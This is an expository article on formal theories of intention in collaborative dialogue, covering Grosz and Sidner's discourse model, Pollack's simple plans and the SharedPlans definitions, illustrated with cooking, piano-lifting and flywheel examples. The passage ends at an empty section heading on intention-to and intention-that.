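# Formal Theories of Intention in Collaborative Dialogue and Their Application to Artificial Agents

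## Why collaborative dialogue needs a theory of intention

Formal theories of intention in collaborative dialogue state in logic what agents must believe and intend when they carry out a task together while talking. Artificial intelligence researchers, including Barbara Grosz, Candace Sidner, Martha Pollack, Sarit Kraus and Karen Lochbaum, developed these theories from the late 1980s on. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning and on earlier computer models of conversation. Their best-known theory, SharedPlans, describes a joint plan as a pattern of beliefs and intentions spread across a group's members.

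The work started from a problem about ordinary conversation. In an invented example, Kate and Dan are cooking dinner together. Dan asks, "Where's the big pan?" Kate answers, "I still have the mushrooms to fry." Dan says, "I'll grate the cheese first, then."

Taken literally, Kate's reply doesn't answer Dan's question, since he asked about a place and she talked about mushrooms. Her answer makes sense only if she took the question as a sign that Dan was about to start his sauce, saw that the sauce and the mushrooms needed the same pan, and trusted him to work out the rest. If Dan had been collecting things to wash, the same question would have called for a different answer. Dan's last remark settles who gets the pan first without mentioning the pan. In *Discourse and Dialogue*, Grosz groups the field's problems under two questions: what a series of utterances conveys beyond the meanings of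 the individual utterances, and how context changes what each of them means. In this exchange, the answers to both depend on what Kate and Dan are trying to do.

### Belief, intention, recipe and plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future (Dan intends to serve lasagna tonight), the intention with which someone acts (Dan is grating cheese with the intention of making lasagna), and acting intentionally (Dan is grating the cheese on purpose). Theories of collaboration deal mostly with intention for the future, because partners have to decide who will do what before they act.

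Belief matters more than truth here, because people act on what they believe. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, point out that a speaker also needs beliefs about other people's beliefs. To ask his question sensibly, Dan must believe that Kate knows where the pan is, even though he doesn't know which place she has in mind. By their count, handling a disagreement takes two levels of belief (what I believe, and what I believe you believe), telling a successful lie takes at least three, and believing that someone has lied to you takes four.

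When two people mutually believe something, each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. This sounds like a lot to require, and the linguistic theorists Sperber and Wilson objected that communication does not require people to hold identical beliefs. Grosz and Sidner (1988), in *Plans for Discourse*, reply that joint action does require mutual belief, because agents cannot act together with any assurance without it. That seems right for the pan. If Kate believes she has it first but doubts that Dan has understood this, she should keep hold of it in case he takes it. A computer can still represent the endless series of beliefs in finite space. *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) describes a data structure that does this by looping back on itself.

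In this literature, a recipe is a set of actions and constraints. Doing the actions under those constraints counts as doing some larger action. For example, boiling the pasta, making the sauce, layering and baking, in a suitable order, counts as making lasagna. Every action is complex and needs a recipe, except basic-level actions, which an agent can do at will when circumstances allow, such as turning a knob. Dan may know a dozen recipes for lasagna without planning to use any of them. For this reason, the artificial agent designed in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) stores the recipes it knows separately from the plans it has adopted. An adopted plan is a state of mind, which Pollack defined as a particular set of beliefs and intentions about carrying out a recipe.

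### What an intention does

Bratman and his co-authors argue that an agent should have intentions, rather than work out the best action afresh at every moment, because deliberation takes time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will have changed by the time it finishes. Bratman (1987) had already treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise an agent's later reasoning as well as its behaviour. Drawing on this account, researchers in artificial intelligence usually attribute three roles to intention.

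An intention prompts means-ends reasoning, which is working out how to do what one intends to do. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today has a specific problem to solve, how to get it, and can think about the library and the bookshop instead of everything else she might do that day.

It also excludes conflicting intentions. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch rules out a plan to buy the book with cash, but not a plan to buy the book and decide later how to pay. This is one reason to leave plans partial.

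Finally, intention guides replanning. In the version that Cohen and Levesque formalize in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), agents track whether their attempts succeed and, according to the 1994 summary *Cohen and Levesque*, are inclined to try again if they fail. Bratman, Israel and Pollack list a different third role, in which an agent's plans shape the beliefs it uses in further reasoning. Someone who plans to attend a meeting, for example, can assume she will be there. They deal with failure separately. If an abandoned plan was the means to an end the agent still intends, the larger plan now has a gap, and means-ends reasoning starts again to fill it. Otherwise, only the original desire remains, and the agent may or may not return to it when an opportunity arises.

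All three roles concern a single agent. Because Dan intends to make lasagna, he looks for a pan, stays home while the dish is in the oven, and looks for another pan if the first one is cracked. But the clash in the kitchen was between Dan's intention and Kate's. The single-agent account doesn't explain why Kate's intention should give Dan a reason to grate cheese. He has to know about her intention, which usually means they have to talk, and he has to care whether her dish succeeds.

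### Grosz and Sidner's model of discourse

In *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986), Grosz and Sidner proposed that every discourse has three distinct structures, which earlier work had tended to conflate.

The linguistic structure consists of the utterances, which group into segments much as words group into phrases. Speakers often mark the start or end of a segment with expressions such as "first", "but anyway" or "incidentally". The evidence for segments was credible but limited at the time. Researchers had found longer pauses at segment boundaries and slower speech at the start of a segment. When William Mann asked several people to divide the same dialogues into segments, they agreed except about utterances near the boundaries. Grosz and Sidner knew of no psychological study of how consistently people place the boundaries.

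The attentional state records what is salient at each moment. Grosz and Sidner model it as a stack of "focus spaces", one for each segment in progress. Each space holds the objects, properties and relations under discussion, along with the segment's purpose. When a new segment serves the purpose of the current one, its space goes on top of the stack. If it instead serves a broader purpose, the spaces of finished segments come off first. The stack determines what many expressions refer to. If the current segment and an earlier one have each introduced a red ball, "the red ball" means the one in the current segment, but "the green truck" can still refer to a truck that only the earlier segment introduced.

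The intentional structure consists of purposes. Each segment has a discourse segment purpose, the intention behind that stretch of talk, which the speaker means the hearer to recognise. A compliment, for example, fails unless the hearer recognises it as one. Many other intentions behind a conversation are not meant to be recognised, such as a speaker's wish to impress.

Grosz and Sidner did not think they could list all the purposes people might have in talking, so they based the structure on two relations between purposes. One purpose *dominates* another when satisfying the second is meant to partly satisfy the first. One purpose *satisfaction-precedes* another when it must be satisfied first.

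Their worked example is a conversation in which an expert talks an apprentice through removing a flywheel. The apprentice can find only one of the two setscrews (he is looking at the wrong wheel), then finds his tool awkward, and then cannot pull the wheel off. Grosz and Sidner assign five purposes:

| Purpose | Who holds it | Dominated by | Must be satisfied before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The apprentice should intend to remove the flywheel | Expert | – | – |
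| 2. The expert should intend to tell him where the other setscrew is | Apprentice | 1 | 3 and 4 |
| 3. The expert should intend to identify another tool for him | Apprentice | 1 | 4 |
| 4. The expert should intend to tell him how to get the wheel off | Apprentice | 1 | – |
| 5. The apprentice should know how to use a wheelpuller | Expert | 4 | – |

This structure differs from a general plan for removing flywheels, which has no step for an apprentice looking at the wrong wheel. Much of what people say during a task concerns such difficulties, so a computer that had only the standard procedure would be unable to follow the conversation when the apprentice needed help.

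A hearer can use marker words, the intention behind each utterance, and shared knowledge of the task to recognise the purpose of a discourse segment. Each narrows the possibilities, and the more one supplies, the less the hearer needs from the others. Grosz and Sidner offered no procedure for combining the three in 1986, but Lochbaum later built one on SharedPlans in *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure* (1998). Grosz and Sidner also admitted that assuming a single purpose for each segment would prove too strong.

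The table shows a more serious gap. Purpose 1 belongs to the expert and purpose 2 to the apprentice, yet the expert's purpose dominates the apprentice's. This leaves unexplained how satisfying one person's intention can be part of satisfying another's. Grosz and Sidner considered a full answer beyond the scope of their paper. They assumed instead that the apprentice, unless he says otherwise, will adopt any intention to act that the expert wants him to have, along with intentions to do whatever smaller actions it requires.

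### The master-slave assumption

Earlier work had made the same assumption. Cohen and Perrault had treated speech acts, such as requesting and informing, as steps in a plan, each with preconditions and effects. The program OSCAR, which Perrault, Allen and Cohen describe, planned its remarks this way. Suppose OSCAR's goal is to enter a room, but the door is closed and the user is inside. The user could open the door, but in the model people do only what they want to do, so OSCAR plans a request to make the user want to open it. If OSCAR believes that the door needs a key and that the user does not know where the key is, it also tells the user that the key is in the closet. The model treats the hearer's decision to go along as a separate step, but requires almost nothing for it. To convince someone of something, for instance, a speaker only has to get that person to know that the speaker believes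 it. Perrault and his colleagues themselves say this trivialises the process.

Other work modeled the hearer. In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), Perrault and Allen gave rules for inferring a speaker's goal from an utterance. One rule is that if someone wants to do an action, she plausibly wants its effects. For example, when a customer asks, "Where are the steaks?", the clerk infers that the customer wants steaks, decides to fetch them, and replies, "How many do you want?" Perrault and Allen tested their account with a program that played an information clerk at a railway station. Hearers in this tradition can also spot obstacles in a plan that the speaker never stated, as when someone asks for the nearest service station and the hearer answers that it is closed. But the plan is always the speaker's, and the hearer's role is to infer it and help.

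In *Plans for Discourse*, Grosz and Sidner called this division of labour the "master-slave assumption" and rejected it, criticising Sidner's own earlier work on plan recognition among others. They suspected that researchers had come to assume it by studying single exchanges, where one party usually wants something and the other supplies it. Over a longer conversation, two people may develop a plan together, in which case the speaker has no finished plan for the hearer to discover. Theterms "speaker" and "hearer" also fit badly, because either party may speak at any point in a segment.

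They also raised a logical objection, which applied to their own 1986 model. That model described purposes in the form "the expert intends that the apprentice intend to remove the flywheel", but many philosophers hold that one can intend only one's own actions. Earlier theories had used this nested form without defining it, and the ordinary notion of intention does not cover it.

Grosz and Sidner's best-known argument involves no language. Two children, one with blue blocks and one with green, decide to build a tower together. Grosz and Sidner deny that the children's plan is any combination of one child's plan for a blue tower with gaps in the right places and the other's plan for a green tower with gaps to match. The example is persuasive up to a point, because two such private plans could fit together by luck, and nobody would then say that the children had planned the tower jointly. But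 it leaves open whether joint planning also requires a new kind of intention or only the right beliefs about each other's ordinary intentions.

The older picture is adequate for a railway information desk, where the passenger has somewhere to go and the clerk is there to help, but it fits two cooks in a kitchen much less well.

### Kate and Dan's dinner

The example of Kate and Dan comes from *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996), the fullest statement of the SharedPlans theory. Grosz and Kraus meant their model as a basis for building computer agents that collaborate fully with people and with each other, and as a framework for the purposes behind a dialogue. They expected designers to use the formulas as a specification of what an agent has to work out for itself and what it has to tell its partners, not to have a machine run them directly.

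They grant that making a meal may not be an ideal job for a robot. But nearly every reader knows how to do it, and it has the features of the work they had in mind for machines, such as scarce equipment, limited time, and a mix of solitary and joint tasks in which each party has only partial knowledge.

In Grosz and Kraus's example, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan cooks lasagna as the main course, and they make dessert together. Kate needs a plan for the appetizer and Dan needs one for the lasagna, but neither has to know the other's plan in full. They do have to keep the plans from conflicting. They can't both use the same pan at once, for example, so each must watch for such conflicts when choosing how to cook, and tell the other on noticing one. For the dessert, they must also settle the details together and mutually believe that they have done so. They may start cooking before they finish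 planning. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs but not chosen a recipe, or she may have the recipe but not yet know how she will do some of its steps.

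## From one agent's recipe to the first SharedPlan

Kate and Dan's shared plan for dinner contains plans that each of them has alone, so a theory of shared plans needs a definition of a single agent's plan. Grosz and Sidner took theirs from Martha Pollack, who had developed it so that a computer could give useful answers to people whose plans were not going to work.

### A question that rests on a mistake

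The main example in Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986) is a computer user who says, "I want to prevent Tom from reading my mail file," and asks how to set the file's permissions to "faculty-read only". The user thinks this setting will shut out everyone who isn't on the faculty. Tom isn't on the faculty, but he is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to the system manager. If the person answering only supplies the command, the user will wrongly believe that the mail is safe from Tom. It would be better to add that the command won't keep him out.

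To give the better answer, a program has to work out the user's plan, including its mistake. The usual way of representing actions made this hard. Ramsay's 1991 review of *Intentions in Communication* describes most earlier work in the area as an attempt to write speech acts in the notation of STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. An operator in this notation represents a type of action and has a precondition, which must be true before the action, and an effect, which is true afterwards. Later systems added a body, which lists smaller actions. A plan is a combination of operators that leads from the present state to the goal.

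Pollack objected that nobody had said whose beliefs the operators represent. For example, one of James Allen's rules lets a program reason that if someone wants a condition to hold, she may want to do an action that has this condition as its precondition. If only the program believes that the action has this precondition, it learns little about her from the inference, and if she believes it, the program has no obvious way of knowing that she does. Allen's program had a single set of operators and treated them as both parties' beliefs.

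Such a program could still catch some mistakes. Suppose its operator for shutting someone out of a file includes the precondition that the person is not the system manager. The program could detect that the user's plan relies on this operator and report that Tom fails the precondition. Pollack grants that existing systems could in principle have done this, though none had. But the user may know that Tom is the system manager and not know that system managers can read everything. Her version of the operator then lacks the precondition, and the program cannot represent her version because it stores only the correct one.

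Grosz and Sidner also criticized the operators themselves. An operator for opening a door might have the precondition that the door is closed, the effect that it is open, and a body in which the agent puts a hand on the knob, turns it and pulls. This description doesn't specify which of the three actions make others possible, whether their order matters, or which of them opens the door. The notation also has no natural way to describe simultaneous actions, which is a problem for a theory of people acting together.

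Pollack's alternative was to treat the plan as a state of mind. Suppose someone wants to find out how Kathy is feeling, believes she is in hospital, and plans to ring the hospital and ask for her room. Kathy has gone home, so the call won't achieve the goal. The caller still has a plan in Pollack's sense, and that plan explains why they are looking up the hospital's number. It wouldn't count as a plan if a plan had to be a route from the present situation to the goal.

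### Pollack's simple plan

Pollack's formal definition covers what she calls simple plans. At time *t1*, an agent *G* has a simple plan to do the act α*n* at time *t2*, by doing the acts α1 to α*n*−1, if and only if four conditions hold. Take someone who means to type a delete command, thereby delete a message, and thereby clean out her mail file:

| Condition | In symbols | In the example |
|---|---|---|
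| She believes that she can do each act | BEL(*G*, EXEC(α*i*, *G*, *t2*), *t1*) | She thinks she can type the command, delete the message and clean out the file |
| She believes that each act generates the next | BEL(*G*, GEN(α*i*, α*i*+1, *G*, *t2*), *t1*) | She thinks that typing the command will delete the message, and that deleting it will clean out the file |
| She intends to do each act | INT(*G*, α*i*, *t2*, *t1*) | She intends all three |
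| She intends to do each act by doing the one before it | INT(*G*, by(α*i*, α*i*+1), *t2*, *t1*) | She types the command in order to delete the message, and deletes it in order to clean out the file |

The last condition requires more than the third. A person may intend to call the hospital about a bill and also intend to talk to Kathy this evening, without intending the call as a way to reach Kathy.

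One act *generates* another, in the philosopher Alvin Goldman's term, if by doing the first the agent also does the second, with nothing further required. For example, saying "How are you doing?" to Kathy generates asking her how she feels. With *enablement*, the agent still has to do something more. In Pollack's example of a mail system, typing "HEADER 15" makes message 15 the current one, so that the delete command will delete it, but the user still has to type that command.

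Simple plans contain only generation, so all the acts in a simple plan happen at the same time, since they are in a sense one piece of behaviour under several descriptions. This severe restriction works for a single typed command, but most of cooking is enablement, as when Dan boils the water so that he can cook the pasta, and cooks the pasta so that he can layer it.

Nothing in the definition requires the agent's beliefs to be true. If one of them is false, and an intention that depends on it therefore can't succeed, the plan is invalid, but the agent still has it. The definition also sorts the ways in which a plan can go wrong. A person answering the question about Tom may attribute the whole simple plan to the user and then disagree with particular beliefs in it:

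- She may think that the user can't do one of the acts. The system might not offer a faculty-only setting, in which case she might suggest moving the file into a subdirectory protected by a password.
- She may think that one act doesn't generate the next. Pollack calls such a plan ill-formed. The user can change the setting, but doing so won't keep Tom out.
- She may think both, and answer that the setting doesn't exist and wouldn't help if it did.

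The three judgements here are whether the user can do the act she asked about, whether she can achieve the goal, and whether the act generates the goal. Pollack points out that only seven of the eight combinations are possible, since a user who can do an act that generates the goal can also achieve the goal.

### Mistakes that make sense and mistakes that don't

The definition as it stands is too generous. Pollack imagines someone who wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on his head. His words reveal that he intends both acts, believes that he can do both, and believes that the one will lead to the other. By the definition he has a simple plan, and an ill-formed one. But this isn't like ringing the hospital after Kathy has gone home. The natural answer to the hospital caller is that Kathy has left. The natural answer to the other man is "Huh?", because the listener can't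 tell why he thinks that standing on his head would help. (Pollack allows that it might, if Kathy were hanging by her feet in gravity boots.)

The listener lacks an explanation of the mistaken belief, so Pollack introduces *conditional generation* to supply one. The formula CGEN(α, β, *C*) means that acts of type α, done when condition *C* holds, generate acts of type β. For example, phoning a place generates getting in touch with a person if that person is there. CGEN concerns types of act, whereas plain generation concerns a particular act by a particular agent at a particular time. Pollack notes that CGEN is one way to read an old-style planning operator, with α as the body, β as the heading and *C* as the precondition. Her theory therefore keeps the operators but treats them as things people believe, so two people can have different ones.

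To make sense of a question, the listener must now find a more general belief to explain each belief that one act generates another. Pollack gives rules for finding these explanations. One rule lets the listener attribute her own belief to the questioner. In the question about Tom, she then assumes the user knows that permissions don't bind the system manager, concludes that the user must be wrong about Tom's job, and answers, "he's the system manager." Another rule lets her attribute her own belief with one condition missing. She then assumes the user knows Tom's job but not the exception, and answers that file permissions don't apply to the system manager. If she suspects both errors, she mentions both.

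If she believes that she and the user both know Tom is on the faculty, neither rule helps. The user's question is then incoherent to her, even though its wording and the plan it reveals have not changed.

Pollack built these rules into SPIRIT, a small program that answered questions about computer mail. It handled only a few key examples, and it always gave the fullest answer it could because it had no way to judge what was relevant. SPIRIT shows that the distinctions can be implemented in a program, but it provides little evidence about how well they would serve real users. Pollack also assumed that the person answering is always right. This is reasonable for a help desk, but in Kate and Dan's kitchen either cook may be wrong about the oven, and neither is there merely to correct the other.

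### Two people and a piano

Grosz and Sidner extended Pollack's definition to two agents. Their main example is two people, here called Kate and Dan, lifting a piano. Kate is at the foot end and Dan is at the keyboard end. In the formulas below, MB means that the two mutually believe something, *A* is the joint action, α*j* is any of the smaller acts, and *Gj* is the one agent who performs α*j*.

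| | In symbols | For the piano |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MB(*G1*, *G2*, EXEC(α*j*, *Gj*)) | They mutually believe that Kate can lift the foot end and Dan the keyboard end |
| 2 | MB(*G1*, *G2*, how the acts α*j* generate *A*) | They mutually believe that lifting both ends at once will lift the piano |
| 3 | MB(*G1*, *G2*, INT(*Gj*, α*j*)) | They mutually believe that each intends to lift his or her end |
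| 4 | MB(*G1*, *G2*, INT(*Gj*, BY(α*j*, *A*))) | They mutually believe that each intends to lift the piano by lifting that end |
| 5 | INT(*Gj*, α*j*) | Each really does intend to lift his or her end |
| 6 | INT(*Gj*, BY(α*j*, *A*)) | Each really does intend to lift the piano by lifting that end |

Clauses 5 and 6 are needed in addition to 3 and 4 because two people can mutually believe something false. If Dan says "OK" while planning to let Kate strain at her end alone, they may hold all the mutual beliefs, but they don't have a shared plan.

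Under this definition, Kate intends only her own actions, and she relies on Dan's lift because of what she believes he intends. No one has intentions about another person's intentions, the nested form that Grosz and Sidner had used in 1986 but had since come to distrust.

Two private plans that happened to fit together wouldn't give either child building the tower of blue and green blocks any belief about the other's blocks, or any intention to build the two-coloured tower by adding to it. Grosz and Sidner's definition includes both, without the irreducible "we-intentions" that the philosopher John Searle proposed in the same volume. They also compare the tower to conversation, since each speaker adds an utterance to what is already there. The comparison fails in one respect, because the children want the tower for its own sake, while people usually talk to get something else done.

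How the separate acts add up to the joint one varies, and Grosz and Sidner distinguish four kinds of SharedPlan accordingly. For the piano, the acts must be simultaneous. Kate and Dan must mutually believe that either one's lift will count as lifting the piano if and only if the other person lifts at the same time. If α is Kate's act, β is Dan's, γ is lifting the piano and *T* is the time, they mutually believe:

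OCCURS(α, Kate, *T*) ⇔ GEN(β, γ, Dan, *T*), and OCCURS(β, Dan, *T*) ⇔ GEN(α, γ, Kate, *T*)

When two people set a table, one can put out the silverware and the other the plates and glasses, in any order, as long as both finish within some agreed period. Grosz and Sidner call these acts conjoined. Other acts form a sequence, such as turning a doorknob and then pulling on it. The door opens only if both are done in that order, but turning the knob doesn't enable the pulling, because anyone can pull on a knob without turning it.

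The table and door examples both extend generation beyond Goldman's definition. He held that an act can't generate something that takes longer than the act itself, but putting out the silverware is over well before the table is set. Grosz and Sidner say they are adapting his definition to cases with several agents, which he had not considered.

In the remaining kind of SharedPlan, one person wants something and the other performs all the actions. Its content is nearly that of Pollack's simple plan with mutual belief added. But a simple plan belongs to someone who already has the relevant intentions, whereas here the person who acts had none of them until the other spoke. The theory therefore has to explain how one person's desire leads to another person's intention.

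### From a desire to a shared plan

Grosz and Sidner's explanation consists of two default rules, which hold unless there is evidence to the contrary. The earlier step is from a desire to a proposal:

MB(*G1*, *G2*, Desire(*G1*, *P*) & Cooperative(*G1*, *G2*) & Communicating(*G1*, *G2*, Desire(*G1*, *P*))) ⇒ MB(*G1*, *G2*, Desire(*G1*, Achieve(SharedPlan(*G1*, *G2*, Achieve(*P*)))))

Under this rule, if two people mutually believe that one of them wants something, that they are cooperative, and that they are talking about this desire, then they also mutually believe that she wants the two of them to form a SharedPlan to achieve it. The rule doesn't apply if they mutually believe that she can achieve it alone. Grosz and Sidner leave "cooperative" informal, but they mean cooperative both in general and about this sort of thing in particular. Without the second part, the rule would apply even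 to someone who told a friendly colleague that she wanted a house by the sea, and they would mutually believe that she wanted a SharedPlan with him to get one.

The other person still has to agree. Once he has, the two have a partial plan, which Grosz and Sidner write SharedPlan*. They have undertaken to reach the state of mind in the table above but are not there yet. Some of the required beliefs and intentions may be absent, and others may be there but lack detail. Given a SharedPlan*, a further rule leads from a desire to an intention:

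SharedPlan*(*G1*, *G2*, Achieve(*P*)) & Desire(*G1*, Do(*G2*, *Action*)) & Believe(*G2*, Exec(*G2*, *Action*)) & Believe(*G2*, Contribute(*Action*, Achieve(*P*))) ⇒ Intend(*G2*, *Action*)

If two people have agreed to work towards a plan and one wants the other to do something, the other will by default intend to do it, provided he believes that he can and that it will help.

In the piano example, Kate says that she wants to lift the piano. Lifting it takes two people, Dan is helpful about such things, and they are talking about it, so they now mutually believe that Kate wants them to form a SharedPlan. Dan might refuse outright, or indirectly by mentioning that he has hurt his back. He might also agree indirectly, by asking which end to take. Here he says "OK", and they have a SharedPlan*.

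Kate then says that she will pick up the foot end. Since they have just agreed to lift the piano, Dan can infer that she intends to lift that end, thinks she can, and means it as her part of the job. She points to the keyboard and adds, "You get that end," which expresses her desire that Dan lift it. He believes that he can, and that doing so will raise the piano if Kate lifts the foot end at the same time, which she has just said she will do. By the rule, he therefore intends to lift the keyboard end, and he tells Kate so with his second "OK". When one asks "Ready?" and the other answers "Ready", they can both infer that the two lifts are all that is needed, and every clause of the definition now holds.

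Kate could have said in a single utterance that she wants to lift the piano, that Dan should take one end, and that she will take the other. A single "OK" from Dan would then accept the joint project, the division of labour and his own part in it. Grosz and Sidner even count his not interrupting as agreement to form a plan. This is a sensible default, but it relies heavily on silence, and Dan might have stayed silent because he was still deciding.

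The rules also cover requests that fail. In a real dialogue that Grosz and Sidner analyse, a user asks a computer operator to mount a magnetic tape, then says which tape, then asks for it to have no ring, and finally asks whether five minutes would be enough time. Only the operator would do any physical work, so the plan has a single actor. Each remark adds something to the SharedPlan*. For instance, the operator can't properly intend to mount a tape until the user says which one. But the operator replies that they are not allowed to mount that tape. This contradicts the belief that the operator can do the act, so the proposed SharedPlan fails, and the user asks about a different tape.

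Grosz and Sidner regard a SharedPlan as an outside description of what the speakers believe and intend, and they warn against picturing it as a form that the speakers fill in. The speakers don't have to say everything in the description. Because both know that they are forming a plan, each can assume the mutual beliefs it requires unless something suggests otherwise, and can expect the other to do the same. This also partly explains relevance. Kate and Dan mutually believe many things, but only those that their plan requires matter to the conversation.

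Grosz and Sidner have largely escaped the master-slave assumption. In 1986 the apprentice adopted whatever intention the expert wanted him to have. Now the partner must first accept the joint project, and then judge for himself whether he can do the act and whether it would help. But his own preferences enter only as possible "reasons to the contrary". If Dan would rather take the foot end because the keyboard end is heavier, the rule doesn't represent this as something to negotiate. As written, the rule also doesn't require Dan to know what Kate wants, although in the examples she always tells him.

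### Criticism in the 1990 volume

*Plans for Discourse* appeared in *Intentions in Communication*, a collection based on a 1987 workshop. The collection printed commentaries on most of its main papers, including a commentary by the artificial intelligence researcher Jerry Hobbs. According to Hobbs's list of *Publications in Cognitive Science, Cognitive Anthropology, and Literary Theory*, it was called "Artificial Intelligence and Collective Intentionality (A Reply to John Searle)", and Grosz and Sidner wrote a reply. Grosz and Kraus later referred readers to a reply from the 1990 debate for its discussion of the relation BY, a weak point in the SharedPlan definition.

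According to the definition, Dan intends to lift the piano by lifting the keyboard end. Taken literally, this is odd, because nobody can lift a piano by lifting one end. Grosz and Sidner argued that Dan can have this intention because he believes that Kate will lift the other end at the same moment. This is plausible for the piano but less so for the table, where someone would have to intend to set the whole table by putting out the forks.

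The proposed remedy was to replace BY with a weaker relation, Contributes. Lochbaum, Grosz and Sidner (1990) rewrote the definition this way in *Models of Plans to Support Communication*. In their version, Dan intends to lift the keyboard end and intends that lift to contribute to lifting the piano. One act contributes directly to another if it generates or enables the other, or stands in some similar basic relation to it. An act also contributes directly if it is part of a sequence, a repetition, or a set of simultaneous or conjoined acts that makes up the other. One act contributes to another if a chain of direct contributions connects them.

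This suits cases where someone knows that an act matters but not why. In their example, Jack believes he has to find the drain plug on his oil pan before he can replace his oil filter, because his friend Carol told him so. Carol thinks it good practice to change the oil along with the filter, but Jack doesn't know this. He therefore couldn't say whether finding the plug generates or enables anything, but he can believe that it contributes.

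Lochbaum and colleagues also added recipes to the definition. They required a mutual belief about a recipe, which could combine several relations between acts, whereas the 1988 version required a mutual belief about a single relation. In their recipe for upgrading a switch in a telephone network, for example, replacing the switch generates the upgrade, but somebody must first divert the traffic to another switch, which enables the replacement. The earlier definition did not cover enabling acts. Grosz and Sidner had only sketched how they might fit in, using the example of someone eating corn on the cob who says, "Please pass the butter." Passing the butter is a small shared plan that brings about a condition the speaker needs for her private plan of buttering the corn.

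Ramsay objected to something more basic, the volume's reliance on modal logic to represent belief. In the usual modal logics, a person believes everything that follows from her beliefs. Real people don't, and this matters for the cases that led Pollack to her definition. The user with the mail file might know that Tom is the system manager and that file permissions don't apply to the system manager, but not have put the two together. In such a logic she would already believe that Tom can read her file, so there would be no mistake to correct. Likewise, Kate and Dan would mutually believe that they were about to need the same pan as soon as their other mutual beliefs implied it, even if neither had noticed. The objection is a strong one, and Contributes doesn't resolve it. A designer can accept the problem by treating the formulas as a statement of what the agents ought to work out, but they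 are too strong as a description of what people have in mind at a given moment.

### Three defects

When Lochbaum and others tried to apply SharedPlans to longer dialogues and more complicated tasks, further problems appeared. Grosz and Kraus identify three.

The original model assumed that every joint action divides directly into actions by single agents. Lifting a piano together fits this assumption, but Kate and Dan's dinner doesn't, because they are making the dessert together. The dessert is itself a joint action with its own division of labour, while the definition allows each smaller act exactly one agent. One could instead list every stirring and pouring as a separate part of dinner, but then Kate and Dan would need mutual beliefs about all of those acts before they had a full plan for dinner, and the dessert would no longer have its own plan. The assumption also leaves no good way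 to fit Dan's private plan for the lasagna inside the shared one. Lochbaum and colleagues kept the restriction in their revision, though they were already looking into acts with several agents.

The model also failed to commit anyone to a partner's success, which Grosz and Sidner had meant clause 6 to do. If Dan intends to lift the piano, and not just his end of it, then he has a reason to care whether Kate's grip is slipping. Grosz and Kraus reply that this seemed to work only because the examples had a single level. Dinner has more than one level, since Dan makes the lasagna as a contribution to dinner, while Kate fries the mushrooms as a step in making the appetizer. Under the definition, Dan has an intention about his own dish and its place in the meal but none about Kate's frying, so he has no particular reason to leave her the pan. Changing BY to Contributes doesn't help, and may even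 make things worse, because Dan's lasagna could contribute to dinner even if Kate's mushrooms burned. The 1996 theory addresses this by adding a separate kind of intention, directed at the partner's success.

Finally, people often begin a joint task without knowing how they will do it. SharedPlan* was supposed to cover this, but Grosz and Kraus say that nobody ever specified it in detail. It allows some of the beliefs and intentions in the full definition to be missing, but doesn't specify what must be there in their place. If Kate and Dan have agreed to make a dessert but have no recipe, they presumably need to believe that they can find or invent one, and to intend to do so, or else they are only wishing for dessert. Yet two people count as having a SharedPlan* whether they have just said "OK" to the idea or have settled everything except which bowl to use.

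Some of this trouble came from Pollack's definition of a simple plan, which Grosz and Sidner had extended. The definition requires even someone working alone to have a complete recipe, and it does not cover sequences of acts or paying someone else to do part of the job. Grosz and Kraus therefore had to redefine the individual plan as well as the shared one.

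## Intending to act and intending that a partner succeeds

Dan would have a reason to leave Kate the pan if he intended that she fry her mushrooms. But Grosz and Sidner had avoided intentions of this kind, because many philosophers hold that people can intend only their own actions.

### The own action condition

Philosophers call this restriction the own action condition. Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, gives the reasons for it before arguing against it. People can desire almost anything, perhaps even things they know to be impossible, but their intentions seem tied to their own actions. Ordinary grammar also seems to support the condition, since English speakers usually say that Dan intends *to set* the table. "Dan intends that the table be set" is also grammatical, but defenders of the condition read it as short for "Dan intends to do what it takes for him to get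 the table set".

Bratman separates this condition from two looser ones. The first is that people can intend only what they think they control, and the second is that they can intend only what they think their intention will settle. Even the second causes problems for collaboration, because whether Kate and Dan make dinner depends partly on Dan's decision. If Kate intends that they make dinner, she seems to be settling something that is Dan's to settle. If she leaves it to him, it is unclear in what sense she intends it.

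Bratman nevertheless bases his account of joint action on such intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, each participant has an intention of the form "I intend that we J", where J is the joint activity, and also intends that everyone's more detailed plans be compatible. Suppose two people each intend that they paint a house together, but one plans to paint it entirely green and the other entirely purple. They don't share an intention to paint the house unless they are disposed to resolve this difference. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Shared Agency* list Velleman, Baier and Stoutland as critics of the idea that one person can intend a joint act, and add that Velleman later accepted it.

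Ferrero's own argument starts from a simpler attitude, aiming. An agent who aims at a state of affairs is set on making it true, and adjusts its behaviour when something gets in the way. Kate can affect the lasagna only through what she does or refrains from doing, but it doesn't follow that she can aim only at her own actions. People aim at distant results, including results that other people will produce, and sometimes achieve them by watching a process that never needs them to step in. Ferrero then argues that intentions differ from aims in ways that don't limit them to the agent's own actions. For example, intentions are under rational pressure to be stable and consistent with one another, and they reach further into the future.

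Ferrero argues convincingly that I-centred effort and outward-looking goals are distinct, though they are easy to confuse. The argument still leaves a line to draw between goals and wishes, because Ferrero grants that if the link between a person's efforts and a result is too weak, she wishes for the result but does not have it as a goal.

Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, argues that people who act together must be able to act directly on each other's intentions, much as each acts on their own. Kate's intention to bake would then bear on Dan's actions in roughly the way it bears on hers. In the SharedPlans theory, by contrast, her intention affects his behaviour only through his beliefs about it and through his own intentions.

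### Intention-to and intention-that

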